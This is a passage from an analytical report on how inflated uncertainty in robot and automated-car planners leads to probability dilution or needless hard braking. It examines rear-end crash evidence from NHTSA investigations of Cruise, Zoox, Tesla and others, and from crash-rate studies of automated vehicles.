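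Dilution probably played a part, since the computed risk fell while the robot spent slightly more time in collision. But in this corridor, inflating the pedestrian forecasts helped and inflating the uncertainty about the robot's own position hurt, whether or not the other was inflated. The worst result came from inflating only the position uncertainty. Inflating the forecasts as well raised success from 47.3% to 67.3%, so the table doesn't support the idea that inflating both was the problem. The medium-density scene shows much the same pattern, except that inflating the forecasts made almost no difference when the position uncertainty wasn't inflated.

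The difference may come from when each kind of uncertainty applies. The pedestrian forecasts started fairly narrow and widened with each step. A widening forecast for a pedestrian off to one side first raises the computed risk and only later dilutes it, so the planner still had warning of people nearby. The uncertainty about the robot's own position was there from the first step, so it could dilute the computed risk from a pedestrian directly in front.

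Some of the failed runs may have been due to poor position estimates rather than a planner taking more risk. Serfling and colleagues raised the noise settings of the robot's positioning software, which can make the position estimate itself worse, especially in a corridor with no landmarks to correct it. Widening only the covariance that the planner receives, without changing the position estimate, would distinguish between the two explanations.

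We can't tell from the collision figures, because they average only the successful runs. They do show that the computed risk was too low in every setting where it was reported. Even the most cautious robot spent about 2.6 times as much of its time in collision as its planner had computed, and for the least successful robot the ratio was over 100. The "inflated" covariances were too wide for the actual position errors, but the collision probabilities calculated from them were still too low.

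It is also unclear how much the planner's hard limit mattered. One formula in the paper caps the collision probability at 5%, while another rejects a path only if the probability is above 95%. If the software used 95%, the limit would almost never have applied, and dilution would have affected the choice of path through the risk penalty in each path's score. When the probability is spread very widely, all paths have nearly the same small penalty, so the planner tends to choose the fastest.

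The planner was designed to account for uncertainty about the robot's position, and with default settings it succeeded far more often than a similar planner that ignored this uncertainty (78.0% against 50.4%). But it did even better when it treated the robot's position as almost exactly known, so it is doubtful that accounting for position uncertainty gave it the advantage.

### Why some planners freeze and others speed up

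The same inflated covariance can lead to either the freezing robot problem or probability dilution, depending on how the planner uses it.

If a planner avoids the whole region where the other object might be, it needs more room as the standard deviation grows, and eventually it freezes. A planner with a chance constraint also keeps further away at first, but beyond a certain standard deviation it comes closer again. The table shows how far each rule keeps a satellite from the other object, for a combined radius of 20 metres and a collision probability limit of 1 in 10,000.

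| Standard deviation | Distance needed to clear the 95% region | Distance needed to meet the probability limit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 390 m | 450 m |
| 500 m | 1,240 m | 1,020 m |
| 1,000 m | 2,470 m | 1,180 m |
| 1,400 m | 3,450 m | 280 m |
| 1,500 m | 3,690 m | None |

When the uncertainty is 150 metres, the two rules are about equally cautious. At 1,400 metres, the minimum separation is less than 300 metres under the probability rule and more than 3 kilometres under the other. With slightly more uncertainty, the probability rule would allow the satellite to fly straight at the other object's estimated position.

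The change can come much sooner for a robot, because people are close and forecasts widen quickly. Applied as written, the inflated forecast setting in the corridor experiment raises the standard deviation from 20 centimetres to nearly 8 metres within 2 seconds. A planner that avoided the 95% region would then have to keep almost 20 metres from each pedestrian, so it would freeze in a corridor 6 metres wide. But a planner that compared probabilities with a 5% limit would keep driving, because it would compute a risk of only about 0.5% from a pedestrian forecast to be exactly where the robot was going.

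## How does braking for a hazard that is not there cause crashes?

Probability dilution affects very uncertain forecasts. When a forecast is fairly precise, a little extra uncertainty can instead push the computed risk over the planner's limit. A car moving at speed may then brake hard to avoid a collision that was never going to happen, and the driver behind may not be able to stop.

### From a wobble to hard braking

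Suppose an automated car is travelling at 15 metres per second, 10 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5, so it will draw level in one second. Its planner predicts that the cyclist will then be 2.7 metres to the side of the car's centreline, with a standard deviation of 50 centimetres. The car will hit the cyclist if that distance is less than 1.5 metres. The planner computes a collision probability of 0.8%, which is below its 1% limit, so the car carries on.

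Now the cyclist's measured direction shifts by 3 degrees towards the car. This moves the position predicted for one second later by only 26 centimetres, but the computed probability rises to 3%. The planner can no longer overtake, and it has 10 metres to slow to the cyclist's speed. Allowing for a 0.2-second delay, it has to brake at just over 6 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop for most drivers.

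The cyclist may have been steering round a pothole, or the measurement may have been slightly off. The reaction is extreme partly because a fixed limit allows only "go" or "don't go", and partly because the forecast changed so late. If it had changed when the car was 30 metres back, braking at less than 2 metres per second squared would have been enough.

Inflating the uncertainty leaves no room for such errors. With a standard deviation of 60 centimetres instead of 50, the computed probability is 2.3% even if the cyclist rides straight. A planner that computes this early can brake gently, but if it does so only at the last moment, it brakes hard for a cyclist who has done nothing unusual.

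### What happens to the driver behind

If one car follows another at 15 metres per second with 15 metres between them, the gap is one second, half of what drivers are often taught to leave. If the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, that car needs 41.25 metres to stop.

If the leading car also brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in 18.75 metres. With the original 15-metre gap, the follower has only 33.75 metres in which to stop, so the cars collide. If the leading car brakes at 3, it stops in 37.5 metres, and the follower has 52.5 metres, which is enough. The cars collide if the leading car brakes harder than about 4.3.

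The table also includes two cases in which the leading car changes its braking after one second.

| What the leading car does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Brakes at 6 until it stops | The follower hits it after 2.4 seconds, going 9 metres per second faster |
| Brakes at 3 until it stops | The follower gets no closer than about 8 metres |
| Brakes at 6 for one second, then holds its speed | The follower gets no closer than 6 metres |
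| Brakes at 3 for one second, then at 6 until it stops | The follower hits it at 3 metres per second |

When both cars brake equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by the leader's drop in speed multiplied by the follower's reaction time. If they brake at 6 metres per second squared and the follower takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 9 metres for every second the leader brakes. A planner that brakes by mistake can still avoid the crash if it releases the brakes within about 1.6 seconds.

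Braking gently at first also helps, because the brake lights come on before the car has lost much speed. But it adds nearly 7 metres to the leading car's stopping distance, and if someone really is in the road, that extra distance may matter more than the risk of being hit from behind.

A motorcyclist who is already catching up has even less time. Suppose the car is doing 10 metres per second and a motorcyclist 10 metres behind is doing 15, intending to move out and pass. If the car keeps its speed, the rider would reach its bumper in two seconds. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the rider reaches it in less than 1.2 seconds, which is shorter than the reaction time, and hits it at a relative speed of 12 metres per second without having braked.

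### Cruise

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The agency had received three reports of Cruise cars being hit after they braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. All three crashes happened with a safety driver on board. The investigation also covered cars that had stopped and stayed where they were.

Investigators examined 7,632 times the software had commanded hard braking. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the summary that closed the case on 20 August 2024, explains that thresholds such as the rate of deceleration determined which events counted, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". The total therefore includes stops that may have saved someone's life. NHTSA found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian,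 cyclist or motorcyclist.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three ways in which its software could brake unexpectedly when somebody was close behind:

- It could wrongly predict where the person behind was about to go.
- Its sensors could become less precise because that person was so close.
- It could react to a supposed danger ahead that had nothing to do with the person behind.

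Braking may help if a motorcyclist is about to cut in front of the car, but it is close to the worst thing the car can do if the motorcyclist is staying behind or passing safely. In that case, the planner can cause a collision by braking to avoid one.

The second shows that uncertainty can cause trouble even when nobody has inflated it. The sensors become less precise when someone is close enough to make sudden braking most dangerous, so a planner that slows down whenever precision drops will brake at a bad time. It will probably do so more often if a designer has also widened the uncertainty as a precaution.

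Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion. It had identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, and it told NHTSA that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. In July 2024, NHTSA asked Cruise to file a recall so that the case could close, and Cruise filed one on 9 August for all 1,194 of its cars. It had already changed the software, partly during 2023 and partly while its cars were off the road after one dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, as ABC News reported in *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise autonomous*.

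### Zoox

The case against Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began with two crashes in five days, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. Zoox described the crashes in the chronology it filed with its recall.

On 24 April 2024 in Las Vegas, a motorcyclist accelerated behind a Zoox vehicle, apparently to overtake it. The vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside, and the motorcycle hit it from behind. Claims Journal (2025), citing the company's filing, reports that the software could overreact when a traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The nonexistent hazard in this case was the predicted collision with a real cyclist.

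On 28 April in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed behind it from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7589*, a copy of the crash report, gives a speed of 7 miles per hour and describes the vehicle as having just set off from a traffic light.

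Braking at that speed makes only a small difference to how far a vehicle travels, but a rider passing close behind the bumper may need all of that space. If the 7 miles per hour was the Zoox vehicle's speed and it braked at 6 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in half a second. One second after it began braking, it would have been about 2.3 metres further back than if it had kept going.

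NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May. *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), its letter to Zoox, describes the danger as especially acute for people behind, who can't reasonably anticipate the braking. NHTSA asked Zoox to count the times its software had braked harder than 0.4 g, or 3.924 metres per second squared. In the two-car example, braking at exactly that rate would leave the follower about 2.4 metres to spare. NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each month, the path the software had predicted for each road user, and the confidence it had assigned to each prediction. The last two would help investigators tell a wrong forecast from an overcautious response to a good one.

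NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. In its recall, Zoox accepted that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" in some circumstances and may have wrongly anticipated a collision in others. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) gives a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk as examples of triggers.

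The recall covered 258 vehicles, and NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025. Like Cruise, Zoox had already updated its software, and it didn't think there had been a defect. It argued that the situations were unlikely to arise and that the consequences were minor. It also told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred after 28 April 2024 or had ever occurred on its driverless vehicles.

Making the software less cautious in every situation wouldn't have been a sensible fix. Zoox's next recall, in spring 2025, was for the opposite mistake. According to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2025), its software could wrongly predict the movement of a vehicle that approached slowly from the side and stopped, which might leave the Zoox vehicle unable to avoid a crash. Nothing suggests that the earlier fix caused this. Both recalls involved wrong predictions, but extra caution would have helped only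 in the second case and made the first problem worse.

### What the counts leave out

Cruise's 10 crashes and 7,632 hard-braking events work out to about one crash per 760 events. The crash rate for false braking is unknown, because nobody has published how many of the events were false. If only 500 were, and all 10 crashes came from those, the rate would be 1 in 50.

The counts also leave out the crashes that hard braking prevented. If 1 in 100 of the events prevented a collision as bad as the average crash on NHTSA's list, hard braking would have prevented about 76 crashes and contributed to 10, which would make it very valuable. If the rate was 1 in 2,000, it would have prevented about 4 and done more harm than good. The published record is compatible with either rate.

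Even the first figure wouldn't justify the needless stops, because a planner that braked only for real hazards would keep the benefit and avoid most of the harm. Cruise presented data to NHTSA showing that hard braking became less frequent after its updates. This could mean that the software had become better at recognizing danger, or just less likely to brake for any hazard, real or not. Cruise attributes the change to better perception, prediction and planning, which suggests the former, but a count of hard-braking events can't show which explanation is right.

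The closing summaries don't give the number of miles driven either, although NHTSA had asked Zoox for it. Four collisions in 100,000 miles would be alarming, while four in 100 million would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. Cruise's comparison with human drivers does cover frequency, but human drivers also brake unexpectedly for good reasons, so a lower rate doesn't by itself make a fleet safer. Fleet-wide crash rates are better evidence of safety.

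The counts are still useful for showing who gets hurt. Every Zoox collision on the list, and at least four of the ten Cruise crashes, involved someone outside a car. A score that counted only at-fault crashes would leave out most of these.

### Tesla's phantom braking

Drivers call it "phantom braking" when a car slows down with nothing in front of it. NHTSA opened an investigation into this in February 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). The complaints concerned Tesla's adaptive cruise control and the driver-assistance features built on it, not its separate emergency braking system.

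NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without a recall. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars, and NHTSA had reports of phantom braking from about 25,900 of them, or nearly 4%. It had identified no collisions. In a typical complaint, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds at highway speed. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes.

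The following-car calculation helps explain how so much false braking could cause so few crashes. With the same reaction time and braking as before, the gap to the car behind would shrink by about 2 metres in the mildest of those cases and about 16 in the harshest. At 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), even a one-second gap is 30 metres. A driver less than 15 metres behind could still have hit the Tesla, and the risk would have been greater if the Tesla's driver was too startled to press the accelerator.

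Many of the complaints involved shadows on the road on sunny days. Tesla's data were also partly consistent with the cause being its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. If that switch was the cause, the uncertainty was real, because the car had no radar to confirm that a dark patch was only a shadow. The cars may still have been too cautious, but this explanation doesn't require anyone to have inflated their uncertainty.

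In early 2022, Tesla updated the software to reduce the problem, and reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Reports are a poor measure of how often cars brake for hazards that aren't there, because they also rose with publicity and owners may tire of complaining. NHTSA cited the "low demonstrated hazard" when it closed the case, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

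Two fatal crashes in October 2025 raise the more serious possibility that a car could stop completely on a highway and be hit, though neither crash is known to involve phantom braking. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway was using*, matched a crash in Florida to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. A lorry hit a stationary Model 3 in the middle lane of an interstate at night, killing the Tesla's driver. In *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, Lambert matched a similar crash in Arizona, where a pickup hit a stationary Model 3 at three in the morning.

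Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was engaged in both cases. Under the reporting rules, that means it was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. The reports don't include the reason the cars had stopped. The software may have reacted to something that wasn't there or stopped because the driver was unresponsive, or the driver may have braked. Both cars were 2020 models, so the closed investigation didn't cover them. A stationary car is much more dangerous than one that has slowed by 20 miles per hour, because a driver approaching it at 30 metres per second needs 120 metres to stop, even with the good brakes assumed above.

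### Emergency brakes that come on too early

Automatic emergency braking is meant to stop a car when its driver hasn't reacted to a danger ahead. False activations seem to cause crashes more often than Tesla's phantom braking did. The table includes only complaints that owners made directly to NHTSA, because manufacturers collect their own reports in different ways.

| Vehicles | Braking system | Owner complaints | Complaints alleging a crash |
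|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | Cruise control and driver assistance | 1,182 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Emergency braking | 1,294 | 31 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Emergency braking | 106 | 3 |
| Daimler heavy trucks | Emergency braking | 32 | 3 |

If Tesla owners had alleged crashes at the same rate as CR-V and Accord owners, they would have alleged about 28. The most likely explanation for the difference is that emergency systems brake harder, although the complaint totals don't include how hard each car braked. People are also more likely to complain after a crash than after a scare, so these figures don't show how likely a false activation is to cause a crash.

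Some of these complaints may not describe faults. In the CR-V and Accord case, NHTSA noted Honda's view that some customers may not have understood the system's limitations. But many owners complained that dealers had told them the braking was normal, which would not make it any safer. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* counted 475 reports about the Insight and Passport, including Honda's own, and the three crashes allegedly injured eight people.

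NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) expanded the investigation of Daimler trucks in October 2025, when NHTSA had 347 reports from all sources, including 24 of crashes and one involving a death. Daimler had told NHTSA that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by only 5 miles per hour. Three versions of one braking system had similar failure rates, while a competing system on the same models had a significantly lower rate of claims. So false braking isn't an unavoidable result of having emergency brakes. But to know whether the competing system was safer overall, we would also need to know how often each system failed to brake for a real hazard.

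The clearest example of deliberate caution is the camera software in 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles that Hyundai recalled in May 2026. According to Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), the software was "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending frontal crash. When another vehicle was close ahead, it could brake suddenly and earlier than the driver expected. Hyundai received 376 reports between October 2024 and April 2026. Four described crashes in which another vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly causing four injuries.

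Hyundai began investigating in January 2025 after an owner complained to NHTSA, and it reproduced the early braking in its own vehicles that June. It first proposed a service campaign, but decided on a recall after feedback from NHTSA. The new software changes when the system brakes and how close the vehicle ahead has to be to trigger braking, "to better align with operator expectation".

It is reasonable to match drivers' expectations, because braking that surprises the driver has probably surprised the driver behind too. But this doesn't necessarily minimize total harm, since automatic braking is most useful when the driver isn't expecting to brake. Hyundai's report lists four crashes from braking too early but gives no estimate of how many frontal crashes the early braking prevented. Braking later could allow some of those to happen.

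## Are cautious automated cars hit from behind more often?

Recalls and complaints show that needless braking can cause rear-end crashes, but they can't show whether automated cars are hit from behind more often than other cars. That requires crash counts, miles driven and a human rate for comparison. The test cars that companies drove in California up to 2020 were hit from behind much more often per mile than cars driven by people. Waymo's driverless cars seem to be hit about as often as human-driven cars, or somewhat less often.

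### What California's reports record

In September 2014, California began requiring a permit from any company that tests automated cars on its public roads. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) describes the reports that permit holders had to file up to 2020. Companies had to report every crash within 10 days, however minor, whether a person or the software was driving. Once a year, they also had to report the miles each car had driven in automated mode and every disengagement, an unplanned switch from automated to human control.

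Disengagement counts are a poor measure of both safety and caution. Suppose one test driver takes control 20 times because the car has frozen at a junction, and another takes control 20 times to stop the car from hitting a pedestrian. Both cars have 20 disengagements, although one is too cautious and the other is dangerous. A third car brakes hard for 200 shadows but has no disengagements, because it carries on by itself each time.

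The number of takeovers also depends on the test driver and the streets. A nervous driver takes over more often, which raises the number but probably makes the test safer. If a car has no test driver, nobody in it can take over. A company can also lower its number by testing somewhere quieter. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, said in 2017 that its cars had 39 times more interactions in San Francisco than in suburban Phoenix.

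For a study of crashes from behind, the most useful part of these yearly reports is the mileage.

### The early test cars

Goodall read 256 crash reports from October 2014 to March 2020. In 122 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the automated car from behind while its software was driving or just after a person took over.

The human figures come from a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 US drivers between 2012 and 2014. Both the study's recordings and California's forms include small bumps that nobody would report to the police, so the two sources cover similar crashes. Goodall weighted the human figures by age because the study had recruited many young and old drivers.

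| Vehicles | Struck-from-behind crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All automated cars | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

The automated cars were hit from behind nearly five times as often per mile as human drivers in general. But human drivers spend much of their time on quiet roads and freeways, where they are rarely hit from behind. Judging by where their crashes happened, Cruise tested mostly in central San Francisco and Waymo mostly along commercial roads in suburban Mountain View.

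The gap is smaller when the automated cars are compared with human drivers in similar surroundings. Waymo's rate is just above the top of the human interval for business and industrial areas, but the two intervals overlap, and Goodall treats the difference as statistically insignificant. Cruise's rate is far above the human rate for urban areas. But that human rate is based on only about five crashes, and few American cities are as dense as San Francisco, so Goodall could not rule out that the difference was due to the streets.

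Cruise drove less than a quarter of the miles but had 67 of the 122 crashes, so it accounts for much of the overall figure of 17.2.

### Crashes just after a handover

In 18 of the 122 crashes, the test driver had taken over just before the impact. California's form has a box to show whether the car was in automated mode, and a company could leave it unticked in these cases. Of the 88 crashes reported as manual driving, Goodall found 31 in which the software had been driving until moments earlier, and he counted them as automated.

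Otherwise, the records could hide the crashes that matter most here. For example, a car might stop for a hazard that isn't there, and the test driver might take over to get it moving again. If another vehicle hits the car before it moves, the form will list it as manually driven, even though the software stopped it there. Goodall notes that in many of these crashes the car stood still from the handover until the impact. In others, the test driver may have braked, which would make the software less to blame.

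Leaving out all 18 lowers the overall rate to 14.5, still four times the human rate. Waymo's rate hardly changes, but Cruise's falls from 43.6 to 33.1, which implies about 16 of the 18 crashes were Cruise's. The tick-box has mattered less since 2021, because the federal 30-second rule that applied to the fatal Tesla crashes also covers crashes just after a handover.

### Stopped or still moving?

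Goodall also compared crashes in which the car was stopped with those in which it was moving. The company figures in this table are calculated from the share of each company's crashes that happened while its car was stopped.

| Vehicles | Stopped when hit, per million miles | Moving when hit, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All automated cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Waymo | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Cruise | 13.0 | 30.6 |
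| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |

For automated cars as a whole, the rate of being hit from behind was significantly higher than the human rate in similar areas only for stopped cars. Goodall concluded that if the cars' behaviour contributed to these crashes, the cause was probably where and when they stopped, not how hard they braked. Many of the cars were turning right. Automated cars make a full stop before turning right on a red light, as the law requires, and a driver behind who is watching for a gap in the traffic may assume that the car ahead has already gone.

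This explanation fits Waymo. Its cars had over four times as many crashes while stopped as human drivers in business and industrial areas, and a third as many while moving. It doesn't fit Cruise, whose cars were usually moving when hit and had more than four times the urban human rate of crashes while moving. NHTSA later investigated Cruise for unexpected hard braking, which could explain these figures, but San Francisco's traffic could also explain them.

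The human figures in the table may also be misleading. They imply that only about one in six of the human-driven cars hit from behind had stopped. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) puts the share at 65%, using a national sample of police-reported crashes. The difference may arise partly because Goodall's data include much smaller bumps, and partly because the studies decided in different ways whether a car had stopped. If 65% were right for business and industrial areas, human drivers there would have been hit from behind about 4.9 times per million miles while stopped and 2.7 times while moving. The automated cars' excess would then be larger for moving cars, which would suggest that braking is part of the explanation.

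A car recorded as stopped may have braked hard just before the crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 7 metres per second, one second apart, and the leading car brakes at 6 metres per second squared because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the leading car stops after 1.2 seconds and the follower hits it 0.4 seconds later. A researcher would record the leading car as stopped. In the earlier example at 15 metres per second, the leading car braked equally hard but was still barely moving when it was hit. The same software mistake can therefore be recorded as a crash into a stopped car or a moving one, depending on the car's speed.

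Jang's own argument about braking has the same weakness. Automated cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. Jang takes this as a sign that abrupt braking was not making other drivers hit automated cars more often. The lower share does suggest that unexpected stops were not the main problem. But it would also be lower if drivers were hitting automated cars that were still braking.

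### Driverless Waymo cars

The best independent evidence on newer cars comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to the end of 2024. After removing duplicates, crashes off public roads, events that weren't crashes and cases of manual driving, they had 736 crashes.

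They then read the description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the price of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports for the same urban areas and exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver.

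| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| All crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The first two rows cover only crashes between two vehicles. Each of these crashes has one vehicle in front and one behind, so the human rates are equal.

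Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars. That is nine fewer crashes than the roughly 22 expected at the human rate, and the interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more. It is much clearer that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead less often than human drivers do, even though Waymo had only two such crashes.

The count of nine crashes is also small and depends on judgement. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues judged 209 of 262 front-to-rear crashes too minor to report. If they wrongly excluded a few of Waymo's, its advantage would shrink or disappear. They think they more likely counted too many, because they included every "maybe" and because companies' reports mentioned the police in only 68% of the crashes they were sure a reasonable person would report. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other surrounding areas,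 while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If drivers in the city run into each other more often than drivers in the surrounding areas, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

Another difficulty is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang had a language model read such descriptions and decide which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these. Three people checking each other's work may have done better, but they relied on the same kind of text.

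### What Waymo's injury figures add

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, uses a different method. It divides crashes into eleven types and compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human rates based on police reports. Waymo has continued this comparison on its website, where it adjusts the human rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive.

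By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles and been in 88 front-to-rear crashes with a reported injury. Human drivers would have been in 169 over the same distance, so Waymo had 48% fewer, a statistically significant difference. Its figures to December 2025 showed a 44% reduction, with 57 crashes against 102. The cars themselves improved little between the two dates. Their rate went from 0.33 to 0.32 crashes per million miles, while the expected human rate rose from 0.60 to 0.62, partly because Waymo had added Atlanta, where human drivers have more injury crashes per mile than in most of its other cities.

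These totals include both crashes in which a Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead and crashes in which another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A car that never hit the vehicle ahead, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would have about 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes than a human driver. Waymo's 48% reduction could therefore come entirely from not hitting the vehicle ahead.

Jang's data allow a rough split. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars ran into another vehicle 0.121 times for every time another vehicle ran into them. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 88 crashes gives these estimates:

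| Front-to-rear injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | about 85 | about 9 |
| Hit from behind | about 85 | about 79 |

A difference of six crashes could easily be due to chance. The split is also approximate, because the ratio comes from all companies and only from crashes up to 2024. But crashes in which an airbag deployed give a similar result. Waymo had 34 front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, against an expected 57. The same ratio implies that Waymo's cars were hit from behind in about 30 of them, while human drivers would have been hit from behind about 28 times.

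The expected number of injury crashes also depends on an estimate that people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Waymo raises the human rate to account for these. Without this adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes from behind for human drivers would be about 57, compared with Waymo's 79. Some adjustment is clearly right, but 32% is a national average for all kinds of crashes. People may report rear-end crashes less often than average because the neck pain they often cause appears later. If so, the true human figure would be even higher than the adjusted one.

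A more important problem is that driverless cars often have nobody inside. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 48% of the driverless Waymo cars were empty. Jang finds that someone was injured in 44% of the more serious crashes involving an occupied driverless car, but in only 14% of those involving an empty one. An empty car has no passengers who could get whiplash, so Waymo's injury figures probably overstate how well its cars avoid being hit from behind. The avoided injuries still reduce total harm, though part of that benefit would disappear if empty robotaxis added to traffic.

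On this evidence, Waymo's driverless cars are probably hit from behind in serious crashes about as often as cars driven by people. The 40% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found is possible, but their interval also includes no difference.

This fits the common observation that most crashes involving automated cars are from behind. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, mainly because Waymo has far fewer crashes of most other types.

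### Have automated cars improved since 2020?

The studies differ in almost every way, so we can't conclude that the rate of struck-from-behind crashes fell from 17.2 to 0.26 per million miles.

| | Goodall | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | Any crash, however minor | Serious enough to report to the police | Any reported injury |
| Cars | Test cars with a person who could take over | Driverless cars | Driverless cars |
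| Companies | All those testing in California | Waymo | Waymo |
| Main locations | San Francisco and Mountain View | Phoenix and San Francisco | Phoenix, San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles |
| Human comparison | Recordings from drivers' own cars | Police reports | Adjusted police reports |

A fairer comparison uses the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted before they removed the minor ones. Until June 2025, NHTSA's reporting rules covered almost any contact, much as California's did. Under those rules, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of all types, or about 7.4 per million miles. Its early test cars were hit from behind more often than that, at 10.4 times per million miles. If 36% of the 372 crashes were front-to-rear, as in the whole set of 736, the driverless cars' front-to-rear rate would be about 2.7 per million miles, roughly a quarter of the test cars' rate.

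Waymo's rate probably fell, but the cause is unclear. The cars may drive more smoothly, or other drivers may have got used to them. More than half of the driverless miles were in Phoenix, where traffic is lighter than in San Francisco. Goodall found no clear trend between 2014 and 2020, which suggests experience alone did not solve the problem in those years.

On 16 June 2025, NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for crash reports, similar to those for police reports. Fewer minor crashes will be reported even if the cars drive as before, so anyone who extends this comparison past that date will also have to account for this change.

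### What if the driver behind never reacts?

A simulator can run the same scene with different drivers behind the car. *AETHER*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, tested four driving systems in 55 recorded street scenes of up to 12 seconds. In one version, the surrounding vehicles replayed their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car did. In the other, they could brake for it.

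With replayed traffic, 195 of 656 runs ended in a collision that was not the tested car's fault. Only 9 runs ended that way when the same vehicles could react. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Nearly all of the not-at-fault collisions under replay were the rear-end crashes described earlier, and few of them followed hard braking. Even with a lower threshold of 3 metres per second squared, the tested car had braked that hard in the previous two seconds in only 8% of these crashes, and it was stationary in only 10%. Typically, the tested car drove more slowly than the car that had made the recording, and the vehicle behind kept to its recorded speed and ran into it.

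Replayed traffic therefore makes any slow or cautious driving look dangerous. If a developer counts these collisions, software that keeps up with the recording will score best. If the developer excludes them because the automated car was not at fault, slowing down will seem to have no drawbacks, even when it would cause crashes on a real road.

Real drivers fall somewhere between the two versions. They usually brake for a slow car, but they also look at their phones and take time to react. The simulated drivers who could react followed a standard car-following formula. In its usual form, this formula has no reaction delay, so 9 collisions may be too few. The study did not test how closely the simulated drivers matched real ones.

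### What the crash rates say about caution

None of these studies measured caution. To do that, a researcher would have to know how hard each car braked before the crash, what it was braking for and whether the hazard was real. Automated cars could be hit from behind often because they brake needlessly, but also because they drive in dense traffic or obey traffic laws strictly. A cautious car could be hit less often if it braked early and gently or allowed for the vehicle behind it.

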